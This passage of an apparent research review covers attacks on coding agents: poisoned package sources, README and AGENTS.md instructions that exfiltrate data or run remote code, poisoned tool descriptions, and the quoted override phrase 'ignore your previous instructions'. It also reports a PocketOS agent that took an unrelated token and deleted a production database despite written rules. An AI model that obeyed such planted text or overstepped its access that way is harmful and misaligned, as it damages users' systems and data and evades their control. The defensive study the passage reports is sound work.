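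By contrast, every pairing refused to install the package suggested by the error message. The agents noticed that neither the README nor the project's dependency list mentioned it. They seem to have been checking whether the sources agreed, so an attacker who controls all of the sources could pass the check.

The source problem extends beyond Python. Bagmar and Saraf repeated some scenarios with three models using JavaScript and Rust package systems. Only Opus ever refused an untrusted source, and only when the source was a public server for JavaScript packages.

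Apart from the name and version tests, each scenario used a single example, so other packages or addresses might give different rates. The researchers also had no human control group, so their results don't show whether developers would have caught more than the agents did.

### Changing only the harness

Opus caught the local server in all 10 runs in Claude Code but in only 1 of 10 in Copilot CLI. To confirm the difference, Bagmar and Saraf ran Opus another 30 times in Copilot CLI on an identical copy of the project, and it caught the server in 9 of them. A gap as large as that between 9 of 30 and 10 of 10 would arise by chance about once in 9,000 experiments.

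They attribute the difference to a pause in Claude Code, which normally shows a command for approval before running it. They argue that this gives the model a moment to act on its doubts, while Copilot CLI ran commands immediately. But all of these runs were non-interactive, so nobody was there to approve anything. Changing the harness also changes the system prompt and the tools, so the experiment shows that the harness matters but not which part of it made the difference.

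Claude Code wasn't safer overall. Sonnet caught the public server in all ten runs in Copilot CLI and in none in Claude Code. Bagmar and Saraf credit the security guidance in Copilot CLI's system prompt. With changed settings, Sonnet caught the server in all ten runs in Claude Code and in none in Copilot CLI. On the two hardest kinds of wrong name, it caught 55 of 60 in Copilot CLI and 37 in Claude Code. A company that has tested a model in one harness can't assume the results will hold in another.

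### What a security prompt adds

A user could tell the agent to be careful. Bagmar and Saraf tried three such instructions with the Codex models on two of the traps. Each figure in the table is the share of 15 runs in which the agent caught the trap.

| Instruction added to the prompt | Hidden source | Flawed version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Be careful about security | 33% | 0% |
| Verify package names and sources, and warn about anything suspicious | 87% | 0% |
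| Flag the specific settings that add or replace a source | 93% | 0% |

The baseline of zero is probably too low, since the same models caught the hidden source in 9 of 30 runs in the main experiment, but the gain is still large. However, the most specific instruction named the setting that the trap used, and a user who knew to name it could have looked for it in the files.

None of the three instructions mentioned versions or helped with the flawed version. When Bagmar and Saraf told Sonnet to check versions against published security flaws, it caught one flawed version in 10 of 10 runs, up from 2 of 10. So the model could already recognize that version as flawed, but usually didn't unless told what to check.

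In another test, Sonnet installed the malicious package from the local server in all ten runs. When the user then asked for a quick security review, Sonnet found the problem all ten times, but too late to prevent the installation.

The JavaScript package installer reports known flaws after it installs a package. With 20 flawed packages, Opus relayed the warning every time, while GPT-5.5 relayed it once. With the Python and Rust installers, which printed no such warning, neither model mentioned any flaws.

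### A check that runs before installation

Bagmar and Saraf also wrote a hook for Claude Code, about 400 lines of ordinary code that inspects each Python install command before it runs. It doesn't ask a language model for an opinion. The hook blocks the command if any of these checks fails:

- The package's name isn't suspiciously close to a popular one.
- The package exists in the public registry.
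- Its first release is at least 30 days old.
- It comes from a source on a trusted list.
- The project's package list doesn't add a source of its own.
- The command doesn't replace the installer's settings.
- The requested version has no known flaw that a later version fixes.

The hook caught 10 of the 11 scenarios it was designed for. It missed the error message because the suggested package was real and its only problem was that the project didn't need it. The models had caught that trap every time but had missed every flawed version. The hook finds those by checking a database, so the two work well together.

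Bagmar and Saraf tested the hook on the traps they had built it to catch, so the result is little evidence of how it would handle new attacks. The hook also reads only one kind of install command, and other tools can install packages without naming them on the command line. A production version would have to check every package about to be installed.

False alarms could be a bigger nuisance than the test suggests. The hook's name and source checks flagged only 5 of the 1,000 most-downloaded Python packages, all with names one letter away from another popular package. That is little evidence of how the checks would treat projects with a legitimate second source. More than 10,000 package lists on GitHub include the server for the graphics-card versions of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The hook as published would block that server until someone added it to the trusted list. A company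 with its own package server would have to add that one too.

### Planted instructions in 500 READMEs

Besides using packages, an attacker can do harm by writing an instruction in a setup guide for the agent to send a private file somewhere. Kao and colleagues built ReadSecBench, a benchmark of 500 README files from real projects in five programming languages, and added an instruction of this kind to each. They counted an attack as successful only if the private data reached an outside server.

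These tests used a computer-use agent with Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is now an old model. The attack succeeded in up to 85% of cases. The programming language and the position of the planted text in the file made little difference. Direct commands worked best. Agents skipped suggestions more often, apparently because they read them as optional.

The requested action mattered more than the wording. In a smaller test with seven trials per condition, the agent followed a README instruction to upload the file in six trials, but followed an instruction to email it in only one. Kao and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to treat email as risky without applying the same caution to file transfers.

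Uploads were more likely when the instruction was on a page that the README linked to. The attack succeeded in seven of seven trials when the instruction was one or two links away, but the number of successes fell to three at four or five links. The researchers conclude that agents should follow at most one level of links. Their own results suggest this would be a weak defense, because an attacker could still put the text in the README or one link away, where the attack worked best.

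The evidence on other models is weaker. In a simulation, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two other models made function calls in 46% to 79% of cases that would have leaked data, but no data left the machine. These four models are as dated as the main model tested. Bagmar and Saraf's results for Opus 4.8 suggest that some newer models inspect a project more carefully, though nobody has reported ReadSecBench results for them.

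Human reviewers did no better in a small study. Kao and colleagues gave 15 people from a European university three READMEs each and asked them to mark sentences that needed clarifying, revising or removing. None of them identified a planted instruction. In 53% of the 45 reviews they didn't comment on the instruction, and in 40% they criticized only its grammar or phrasing. The researchers deliberately didn't call the task a security review because they wanted to imitate ordinary reading. The result therefore shows that people don't spot such instructions in ordinary reading, but the study didn't test what a security reviewer would find.

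Automatic detectors had mixed results. Some pattern-based scanners flagged almost every README, including 90% of the clean ones, because legitimate setup guides also contain commands and web addresses. Language models asked only whether a file was safe did better than the paper's summary implies. GPT-4o flagged 90% of the READMEs with planted text and none of the clean ones. But when the planted text was on a linked page, GPT-4o flagged only 30% and OpenAI's o3 only 10%.

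### When someone else registers the name

A setup guide can become dangerous even if nobody tampers with it. The Python package tqdm draws progress bars, and people often mistype its name as "tdqm". Bagmar and Saraf found the misspelling in over 960 package lists on GitHub, a rough count that includes copies of the same project. Somebody has registered a package under that name. In the one conversation they reproduce, Claude Opus 4.8 installed tdqm without checking it and later described it as a harmless package that leads to the real one. But all of those projects would install whatever its owner publishes next.

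Language models can also invent package names. In October 2025, someone added 47 AI-written skills to a public repository, and at least two of them had instructions for agents to run a package called react-codeshift. The name blends those of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod, but no such package existed. By January 2026, people had copied the skills so widely that 237 repositories contained the command. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* describes how Eriksen found the name and registered it for the security company Aikido on January 14, before an attacker could.

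The empty package then had one to four downloads a day, and nobody was harmed. Eriksen attributes the downloads to agents following the skills, because unused packages normally have none after the first day. That's likely, but download counts don't show who downloaded the package.

Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, reports a larger test with better evidence. Researchers at an Israeli startup examined 8,265 llms.txt files, which companies put on their websites to guide AI agents through their documentation. The sites belonged to defense contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. 120 of the files, each from a different site, referred to at least one package or web domain that had no owner.

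The researchers registered a handful of these names and published packages that did nothing except contact their server. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company had contacted it, and a few dozen more machines followed. The packages also recorded which programs had started the installation, and these included Claude, Codex and Nous Research's agent Hermes. The test ran on the networks of companies that didn't know about it.

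Checking who published the text or whether it was later edited wouldn't have helped, because the company had published it and only the name's owner had changed. A reader commenting under Schneier's post quotes Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, as saying that the instruction can be benign and "The danger comes later", when somebody else claims an abandoned name.

The mistake is easy to detect until someone registers the name, because the installation fails. After that, the command works, and a check that the package exists will pass. The age check in Bagmar and Saraf's hook would still flag a Python package for 30 days after it's registered, but it wouldn't cover a JavaScript package such as react-codeshift, or an old package with a new owner.

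TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* recommends that companies clean up their documentation and that agents stop treating documentation as instructions to execute. Only the first looks practical, because a user who asks an agent to follow a setup guide wants it to execute the instructions. A company can search its documentation for names that nobody owns and either register or remove them, but it can't do much about copies in other people's repositories.

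### A clean repository and a planted instruction file

Security companies have also published attacks on coding agents in realistic conditions, mostly demonstrations in which researchers attack their own machines. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes one done for 0DIN, Mozilla's program for reporting security flaws in AI systems. The researchers asked Claude Code to get a new project running. The setup notes listed an initialization step that had to come first, and when the agent skipped it, an error message gave the same instruction. The agent then ran the step, which fetched another command from outside the repository and gave the researchers control of the machine.

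Every agent in Bagmar and Saraf's study refused to act on an error message, but the README in that scenario didn't support the message, whereas here it did. The pre-installation hook from their study wouldn't have stopped the harmful command, because that command didn't install a package.

Hall and Engelbrecht go too far when they say that no scanner or human reviewer would ever catch the attack, because the harmful command isn't in the repository. The project included a short script that ran whatever it fetched, and a careful reviewer could object to that without knowing what it would fetch. Hall and Engelbrecht also describe only one demonstration, and they don't name the model or give a success rate.

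Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on October 22, 2026, describes a real attack. The company's software blocked a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing a JavaScript package already known to be malicious, before any code ran. The instruction to install it was in an AGENTS.md file that looked like ordinary engineering notes. The file was in the customer's Downloads folder, and nobody knows how it got there.

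Forever Security proposes that a website put the AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, since web pages can save files there without a click. If the user later starts an agent in that folder, the agent will load the file as its project instructions. The company built a web page to demonstrate that this method works, but the original attacker may have used another. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, adds that Chrome, Edge and Firefox save the file without asking but show a notification, while Brave asks first.

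In Forever Security's tests, the planted file took over Codex in more than 90% of attempts. A different file, written by the company for Claude Code, leaked a login token in about half of attempts. The two tests had different goals, so they don't show that Claude Code is safer. The company also reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. It sells protection against such attacks, and David could not independently check its usage figures.

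Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as designed. But the harness determines which files count as project instructions, and it could require the user's approval before loading these files from a folder that websites can write to. Until then, users can avoid this attack by not starting an agent in Downloads.

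## Which text an agent obeys when sources disagree

The texts an agent reads often conflict. An instruction file may specify `print` where all the code uses logging, or a README may include a request for an upload that the user never mentioned. AI companies train their models to settle such conflicts partly by giving text from some sources priority over text from others. This ordering, called the instruction hierarchy, is meant to stop prompt injection, but it may also be why agents keep following stale instruction files.

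### OpenAI's levels of authority

The term "instruction hierarchy" comes from *The Instruction Hierarchy*, a 2024 paper by Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI. In Xu and Wu's summary, a model learns to follow system and user messages ahead of text that tools return. If a web page contains the words "ignore your previous instructions", the model should treat them as part of the page and carry on with the user's task.

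In May 2024, OpenAI (2024) published the first Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. Each message in a conversation already had a role, such as developer, user or tool. The October 2025 version, from OpenAI (2025), has these levels, from highest to lowest:

| Level | What belongs to it |
|---|---|
| Root | Rules in the Spec that nobody can override |
| System | OpenAI's other rules and its system messages |
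| Developer | Instructions from whoever builds a product on the model |
| User | Instructions from the person using the product |
| Guideline | Defaults, such as style, that context can override |
| No authority | Tool output, the model's own earlier messages, and quoted text in anyone's message |

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, and mention no change to these levels.

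To decide which instructions to follow, the model first collects those in the plain text of system, developer and user messages. It then drops any instruction that conflicts with a higher-level one, is replaced by a later message at the same level, or appears to be a mistake. It treats instructions in tool output as information unless someone with authority has delegated some of that authority to the output.

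### Anthropic's position

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) focuses more on who gives instructions than on the messages that contain them. Claude takes instructions from three "principals": Anthropic, operators (the companies and individuals who build on Claude) and users. It generally trusts them in that order, though Anthropic says this isn't a strict hierarchy.

Tool results, documents and search results are "conversational inputs", and Claude should treat any instructions in them as information. For example, if a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take their presence into account but do what the user wants.

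Anthropic also lets Claude judge how reliable an input is. Claude may reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool, but should be skeptical of a low-quality website. This distinction is hard to apply to the attack described by Bouras and colleagues, in which a planted test file prints a false note about a signing key. The test runner may be reputable, but the attacker wrote part of its output, so Claude would have to believe the count of failed tests while doubting the note beside it.

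### Where documentation falls in the order

The table applies OpenAI's levels to the documentation that agents read. OpenAI doesn't discuss every case, so some of the entries are inferences.

| Text | How it usually arrives | Authority under the Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description | In a system or developer message | Unclear |
| Instruction file loaded by the harness | User message | User |
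| Skill | Added to the conversation | Depends on the role the harness gives it |
| README, API guide or source code | Tool output | None, unless delegated |
| Error message | Tool output | None, unless delegated |

A third party's tool description is hard to rank because its position suggests one level of authority and its author suggests another. In OpenAI's Model Spec, a system or developer message lists the available tools with their documentation. Judged by position, the calculator's false rule about outgoing mail would therefore outrank the user's instructions. But the Model Spec also gives JSON in any message no authority by default, and tool definitions are usually JSON. Anthropic's examples of conversational inputs don't include tool definitions, though the maker of a calculator is neither an operator nor a user.

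A sensible reading is that a tool's description can set rules for calling that tool but not for using other tools, though neither company states this. In practice, project files seem to take priority over tool descriptions. Xu and Wu cite *Harness-IF*, a 2026 benchmark by Huang, Que and colleagues, as evidence of this in coding agents.

A README has no authority by default, but the user can give it some. Under guidance OpenAI added in October 2025, when a user asks for a new feature, the model should normally act in line with README and AGENTS files and relevant code comments, even if the user doesn't mention them. It should follow instructions that the user clearly intended and that carry little risk, ignore those unrelated to the task, and ask about any that might be intended but could have serious side effects. In other cases, it should make its best guess and state prominently in its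 answer that it did so.

Even an explicit request to follow a document doesn't cover everything in it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the assistant to follow the security procedures on a company wiki, where an attacker has added steps to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The assistant should point out these steps and ask for confirmation. The assistant can spot them because they look wrong for a security update. A planted package source in a setup guide looks much more ordinary, and most of the agents Bagmar and Saraf tested usually installed from it.

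When an instruction file comes from an unknown contributor, the harness may determine the file's authority before the model reads it. OpenAI discusses AGENTS files as tool output that users implicitly trust, but Codex CLI delivers them in a user message, which gives them the user's authority without relying on that trust. The model usually can't tell who wrote a given line, so a line from an unknown contributor gets the same authority as the rest of the file.

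A file's location is a poor guide to who wrote it. OpenAI suggests that an AGENTS.md file in the current directory is probably more trustworthy than a text file in a downloads folder. But in the attack that Forever Security reported, the AGENTS.md file was in Downloads, which could also be the agent's current directory.

The same file can also have different authority in different projects. Dos Santos and colleagues note that some teams keep a CLAUDE.md file containing only an instruction to read AGENTS.md. An agent that follows this instruction receives AGENTS.md as tool output, whereas a harness that loads AGENTS.md directly puts it in a user message.

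Text can gain authority when one agent delegates to another. Under Anthropic's rules, an agent that assigns subtasks acts as an operator or user for its subagents and treats their replies only as information. These roles imply that if the first agent copies an injected instruction from a README into a subtask, the subagent will receive it as a request from its operator or user. A careful first agent would leave the instruction out.

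### How well models keep to the order

OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models don't fully follow the Spec. It usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of current behavior, and training can have unintended effects or fail to cover unusual situations. OpenAI reports broad improvement over time on its own tests, which it says consist of 596 prompts covering 225 points in the Spec. Each prompt is a short conversation, so the tests are a limited guide to how an agent behaves after reading dozens of files and tool results.

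Bouras and colleagues tested a coding agent on five longer tasks, all Python repairs, and planted instructions in five places: the README, AGENTS.md, a skill, source comments and tool output. Under three ordinary permission schemes, the agent carried out the planted action in 33 to 47 of 75 runs. Some of these schemes could block a call, so the model may have obeyed more often. However, obeying AGENTS.md isn't necessarily a breach of the hierarchy, since harnesses often load it as an instruction.

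The rates for poisoned tool descriptions ranged from below 1% to about half depending on the model, which also suggests that some models resist planted text far better than others. Training may narrow the gap. Xu and Wu cite *IH-Challenge*, a dataset that Guo and colleagues released in 2026 to strengthen the hierarchy in frontier models.

The hierarchy also seems to have little influence on conflicts about facts. The model's own earlier messages have no authority under the Model Spec, yet in the calendar experiment by Xu, Yin and colleagues, agents often reused a field name from an earlier call when the current tool definition listed a different one. Those models came from other companies, whose training may differ, but the result is a reason not to predict behavior from rank alone.

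### Xu and Wu's explanation of why stale files win

In Xu and Wu's experiment, about nine in ten choices followed the stale instruction file. They attribute this to three causes acting together. People write descriptions of the code as commands, which still read as orders after the code changes. The harness delivers the file as an instruction but the code as tool output. Training has taught the model to rank tool output below instructions.

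If this is right, we should expect an agent to follow the stale file even after noticing that the code conflicts with it. Claude Code usually did. The evidence from Codex CLI is less clear. Codex CLI must have noticed the conflict when it rewrote the code to match the file, but most of its other replies don't show whether it did.

The explanation also implies that another instruction could reverse the outcome. The outcome did reverse when a sentence in the user's personal file told the agent to follow the code wherever it disagreed with the project file. The project file's wording and place in the context stayed the same, so that sentence caused the change.

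Xu and Wu argue that the sentence prevailed because it addressed the exact situation, a disagreement between documentation and code. Order doesn't explain the result, because the personal file comes first in both harnesses and a rule that later instructions replace earlier ones would have favored the stale line. The hierarchy doesn't settle conflicts between instructions of equal rank. According to Anthropic's documentation, as quoted by dos Santos and colleagues, Claude may choose arbitrarily between two contradictory rules.

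Xu and Wu didn't test the three causes separately. They never rewrote the stale line as a plain description, delivered it as tool output, or compared models with different training. They point out that Codex CLI followed the file without the emphatic preamble that Claude Code adds, so the preamble isn't necessary. But Codex CLI ran a different model, so the preamble may still matter for Claude Code.

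### Other explanations

The agent may treat the file as a statement of how the team wants new code written, since existing code can include mistakes and unfinished work. A new employee who found `print` in the guidelines and logging in the code might also follow the guidelines and mention the discrepancy. Claude Code's remark that existing modules "go against CLAUDE.md" fits this explanation as well as it fits the hierarchy.

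Agents may also be better at following a written rule than at picking up a convention from code. In experiments by Mohammadi and colleagues, agents often failed to copy the existing code even when there was no written standard. No instruction outranked the code in those runs, so ranking can't explain the failure.

When there was a written standard, agents always followed it over the code, although an agent that opens either file receives it as tool output. This suggests that agents can give a file priority even when it doesn't arrive as an instruction. It doesn't refute Xu and Wu, though, because the task included an instruction to reread the standard, which gave it some of the user's authority.

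Rank alone also can't explain why Claude Code mostly departed from the stale file on money and configuration, since those lines reached it in the same way as the others. If it did so to avoid errors, rank was only one factor in its choices.

The second prediction doesn't help choose between these accounts, because a clear instruction to follow the code should work under any of them. A better test would give agents the same stale line once in a user message and once in a file they open on their own. If the hierarchy is the main cause, the line should have much less influence in the file. Until someone runs that comparison, Xu and Wu's explanation is plausible but unproven.

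### The conflict between the two protections

A model that gives little weight to retrieved text is harder for an attacker to redirect with a comment or test result. But current code is also retrieved text, so when it contradicts an old instruction file, the same caution can lead the agent to discount the code, even though the code is more accurate.

Ranking code above documentation keeps an agent from following stale documentation, but gives more weight to text that an attacker may be able to edit. Suppose a project's AGENTS.md requires every database query to go through a function that makes user input safe, and an attacker contributes several modules that skip it. An agent told to follow the existing code might copy those modules and add a new vulnerability, even though AGENTS.md was right.

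Neither Xu and Wu nor Bouras and colleagues tested this risk, so its size can only be inferred. Xu and Wu's projects contained no malicious code, and the error was always in the instruction file. Bouras and colleagues planted instructions in source comments but did not test a rule that puts code ahead of documentation.

The risk of an attacker steering an agent through a project's coding conventions may be small when the attacker can change the whole repository, because they could also edit AGENTS.md, which would probably work better than changing a convention across many modules. The risk is greater when the instruction file is reviewed carefully and the code isn't, or when outside code enters the project through a copied library. Small projects are also more exposed, because a few bad modules can look like the project's usual practice.

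The two protections conflict less if the agent uses code only as evidence of how the project works. If every module uses logging, the agent can reasonably conclude that the line about `print` is out of date, but it still can't treat a comment in one of those modules as permission to install a package or send a file somewhere. Both companies' rules allow this distinction because they treat tool output as information, and OpenAI lets a model set aside an instruction it suspects is mistaken. The hierarchy as written therefore doesn't require the agent to follow the stale file.

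An attacker can get around the distinction between information and commands by planting a false fact. The note that a signing key has changed is information, but an agent that believes it may replace the key. OpenAI recommends asking before any potentially harmful action when the origin of an instruction is unclear, and the same caution makes sense for facts. If the agent is wrong about logging, someone can easily correct the new code, but replacing a signing key could let an attacker in before anyone notices.

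### Rules and checkable descriptions

Xu and Wu propose a more selective remedy. An instruction file contains rules for the agent, such as "Run the tests before you commit", and descriptions of the code, such as "We use print for progress messages". They recommend training models to follow the rules but check the descriptions against the code. They haven't trained or tested such a model.

A sample AGENTS.md file reproduced by dos Santos and colleagues shows how this would work. The table paraphrases five of its lines.

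| Line | Kind | What the agent could check |
|---|---|---|
| Check types after a series of changes | Rule | Nothing; the line concerns the agent's own work |
| Run single tests instead of the whole suite, for speed | Rule | Nothing, though the reason might no longer apply |
| Install packages with `pnpm install` | Description | Which package manager the project's files are for |
| TypeScript strict mode | Mostly description | The compiler's settings |
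| Use ES modules, not CommonJS | Could be either | Which of these two ways of sharing JavaScript code the project uses |

The line about ES modules could fall on either side of the distinction. It is a stale description if the team adopted ES modules years ago and has since moved to something else, but a new rule if the team decided this morning to replace CommonJS and hasn't updated the code yet. In the second case, a model that checked the line against the code would discard the instruction the team had just added.

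When code contradicts a line of documentation, an agent should work out whether the line is false or the code is wrong. If a project no longer uses logging, the statement "this project uses logging" is false. If a module records customers' email addresses despite a rule against it, the rule still applies and the module needs fixing. An agent can't always tell which case it faces from the current files, because a project with an outdated convention can look exactly like one with a brand-new rule.

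When a line of documentation contradicts the code, the change history can help show which to follow. If the team changed the code after writing the line, the line may be stale. If the line is newer, it is more likely to be a rule for future work. These dates are only clues, because someone may reformat an old line without rereading it. The team can be clearer by writing down what it means, for example "New code must use ES modules, even though older files use CommonJS".

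## How a wrong call becomes damage, and what stops it

A model will sometimes make a wrong call, however well it ranks its sources. A wrong call does lasting damage only if the agent's credentials permit the call, it takes effect immediately, and nobody can undo it. All three conditions held in the invented example of the 4,200 deleted records. Narrow credentials address the first condition, a confirmation or a delay addresses the second, and a recoverable backup addresses the third. None of these controls depends on why the agent made the call, so they work equally well against a stale example, a planted instruction, and a bad guess.

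Backups work better against deletion than against leaks. If an agent emails a contract to an attacker, a backup doesn't help, because the attacker still has a copy.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes the software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the one its customers were using. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the founder's account, describes these steps:

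1. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, which PocketOS used for testing.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at the hosting company Railway.
3. It looked for an API token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
4. It sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request with the volume's ID.
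5. Railway deleted the volume, including the production data and the backups stored with it.

The deletion took nine seconds. The newest backup that Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to pick up cars from companies that no longer had their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild their records from payments, calendars and emails.

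Railway later recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes an April 27 post by Crane saying so, and Leib (2026) also reported the recovery in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. Railway's response, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that PocketOS had all its data again.

When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, without checking whether the environments shared the volume or reading Railway's documentation. A model's explanation of its own earlier action is weak evidence of the cause, but nothing in Crane's account suggests that a stale example or planted text misled the agent.

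Railway's *Backups* includes the line "Wiping a volume deletes all backups", which Crane quotes. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, as it stood ten days before the incident, described volume deletion as permanent. The PocketOS agent acted without reading these correct warnings. The incident is relevant to stale and planted text because Railway would have run the same request if the agent had copied it from an old guide or a poisoned README.

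### Grigorev's course platform

In the second case, an older description of the infrastructure did play a part. Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering, and used Terraform to manage its servers and database. Terraform keeps a state file that lists the resources it manages, and the command `terraform destroy` deletes everything on that list.

*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* is Grigorev's own account of an incident on February 26, 2026. Grigorev had moved to a new laptop and left the Terraform state file on the old one. Claude Code ran Terraform without it, so Terraform treated the production infrastructure as nonexistent and started creating duplicates. Grigorev stopped the command and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.

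Grigorev then copied the old Terraform folder to the new laptop so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the older one, which Grigorev didn't notice. It then suggested `terraform destroy` as a simpler way to finish the clean-up. Grigorev let the command run, and it deleted the network, the servers and the production database, which held two and a half years of student work.

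The older file was accurate about production, but it was the wrong list for this job because it predated the duplicates. Grigorev still believed that Terraform's list contained only the duplicates. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) likewise traces the loss to a setup mistake on the new laptop.

### What the credentials permit

Crane had created the PocketOS token to add and remove custom web domains, and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. In the post, Crane complains that nobody can restrict Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and that Crane's had access to the whole account, the broadest of four levels. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious.

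Each is partly right. Railway's *Public API Reference*, in a copy from January 2026, listed a project token that worked in only one environment and described personal tokens as having access to all of a user's resources. These levels restrict where a token works, but not what it can do there. A staging token would probably have prevented the deletion, but a token for managing production domains would have needed access to production, and could then probably have deleted the production volume too.

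Of the tokens Railway's *Public API* describes, only those an outside application gets through a login have permissions that depend on what the user approved. In a forum thread started by mariocodesforfun, another customer asked for read-only tokens to use with AI agents. As a workaround, an earlier reply suggested creating a token from an account with a limited role, because tokens should inherit the access of the user who makes them.

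A narrow token helps only if the agent can't find a broader one. Railway now offers an MCP server that leaves no tokens on disk. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach. But an agent with a shell can still search the disk for another token, as the PocketOS agent did, so Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that an agent can't "go rogue" there because the server offers a fixed set of tools.

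### Confirmation and delay

Railway's API deleted the volume as soon as it received the request. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion.

Another customer had already lost a database because of this difference. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) described deleting the wrong one of two volumes through the same API call, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window in the company's volume documentation covered only the dashboard. A reader of that documentation could easily have expected the window to cover the API too.

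Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete on its own, for example by text message or email. A confirmation that the caller can supply is much weaker. The help text for Railway's command-line tool includes the example `railway volume delete --volume data --yes --json`. If `--yes` has its usual meaning, an agent that copies this line confirms the deletion without being prompted.

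A confirmation step can also break legitimate automation. Abdelwahab points out that companies run unattended scripts that rely on the API to carry out authenticated calls immediately. Railway therefore chose to delay permanent deletion, so volumes deleted through the API now also remain recoverable for 48 hours. This gives owners time to notice a mistake without breaking the scripts.

The delay caused a new misunderstanding. In August 2026, meirelon reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that the API returned success but the volume was still there. The deletion had worked, but the volume was still within the 48-hour delay. Checking the result often exposes a silent failure, but here it made a success look like a failure, and meirelon kept repeating the call. That same month, Railway's API guide still described the deletion as permanent and didn't mention the delay, though this error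 at least encourages caution.

A delay also protects only the operations it covers. In docrocket-mad's *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer lost data through a command inside the database, and a reply explained that the safeguards in the PocketOS case didn't apply. muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, received a similar answer about wiping a volume instead of deleting it. An agent could destroy data in either of these ways.

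Another option is to remove the dangerous command. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, writes that version 8 of the database toolkit Prisma has no command for resetting a database. An agent therefore can't reset one by copying the old command from a tutorial. But an agent with the database password could still send the deletion directly to the database.

### Backups beyond the reach of the call

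Crane and Grigorev both had backups, but in both cases the deletion appeared to delete the backups too. Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosted Grigorev's database, deleted the nightly snapshots along with it. Grigorev says in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that nobody tells you about this.

Both recovered because the provider still had data that the customer couldn't see. Railway keeps off-site copies for disasters, though Abdelwahab doesn't say whether PocketOS's data came from one. AWS support found a hidden snapshot and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. To get help that quickly, Grigorev had to upgrade to a support plan that added about 10% to the bill.

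This kind of rescue isn't guaranteed. When antjanlaban asked for any surviving snapshot, the Railway employee replied only that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

Grigorev now keeps backup copies in separate storage that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, a program restores the latest backup into a new database and runs a query to check that it works. Without such a test, an owner may learn that a backup is unusable only after losing the original.

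### CapScope: permissions outside the model's context

The PocketOS agent was working under written rules against destructive actions. In its explanation, it quoted one that forbade irreversible git commands unless the user asked for them. Crane concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", and wants the services to enforce the limits.

The harness can enforce limits too. Bouras and colleagues built CapScope, an extension to a coding agent's harness that checks every tool call against a list of permissions, which they call capabilities. The list is stored outside the model's context, so nothing the agent reads can add to it. A capability pairs a kind of effect with a test on the call's arguments:

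```
capability = (e, φ)
e = read, write or execute
φ = a test that the arguments must pass

A call to tool t with arguments a may run if the agent
holds some (e, φ) where effect(t) = e and φ(a) is true.
```

CapScope allows a read or write only if the file is inside a permitted folder, and a command only if it begins with permitted words. It splits compound commands and checks each part, so permission to run `pytest` doesn't extend to a second command joined to it.

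The false note about a signing key shows how the system works. A user asks for a repair, and an attacker has planted the note in the test output.

1. Before the agent opens any file, a separate model call receives the user's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts what the repair will need.
2. Ordinary code turns this prediction into a ceiling for the whole task. Here the ceiling covers reading the project, writing in `src/` and running two testing commands.
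3. The main agent delegates the test run to a second agent, the runner, which receives permission to read the tests and run `pytest`. A third agent, the patcher, will receive permission to write in `src/`.
4. The runner runs the tests and reads the false note.
5. It tries to replace the key in `src/auth/keys.py`. It has no permission to write, so the harness blocks the call.

A single policy shared by all the agents couldn't do this. The repair requires writing in `src/`, so the policy would have to let the runner write there too.

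Bouras and colleagues compared CapScope with three simpler schemes, using the same team of agents in each. Every scheme had 75 runs.

| Scheme | Runs in which the planted action happened | Repairs completed | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 | 72 | 145 |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 |
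| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 |

The fixed list gave almost no protection because the planted actions were ordinary, such as running one of the project's own scripts. With CapScope, the model still attempted the planted action in 34 runs, so the protection came from blocking the calls, not from the model recognizing the attack.

All three successful attacks used the AGENTS.md file. The main agent reads that file before it delegates work, so text planted there can influence which permissions it requests for the other agents. The ceiling limits such requests but can't rule them out.

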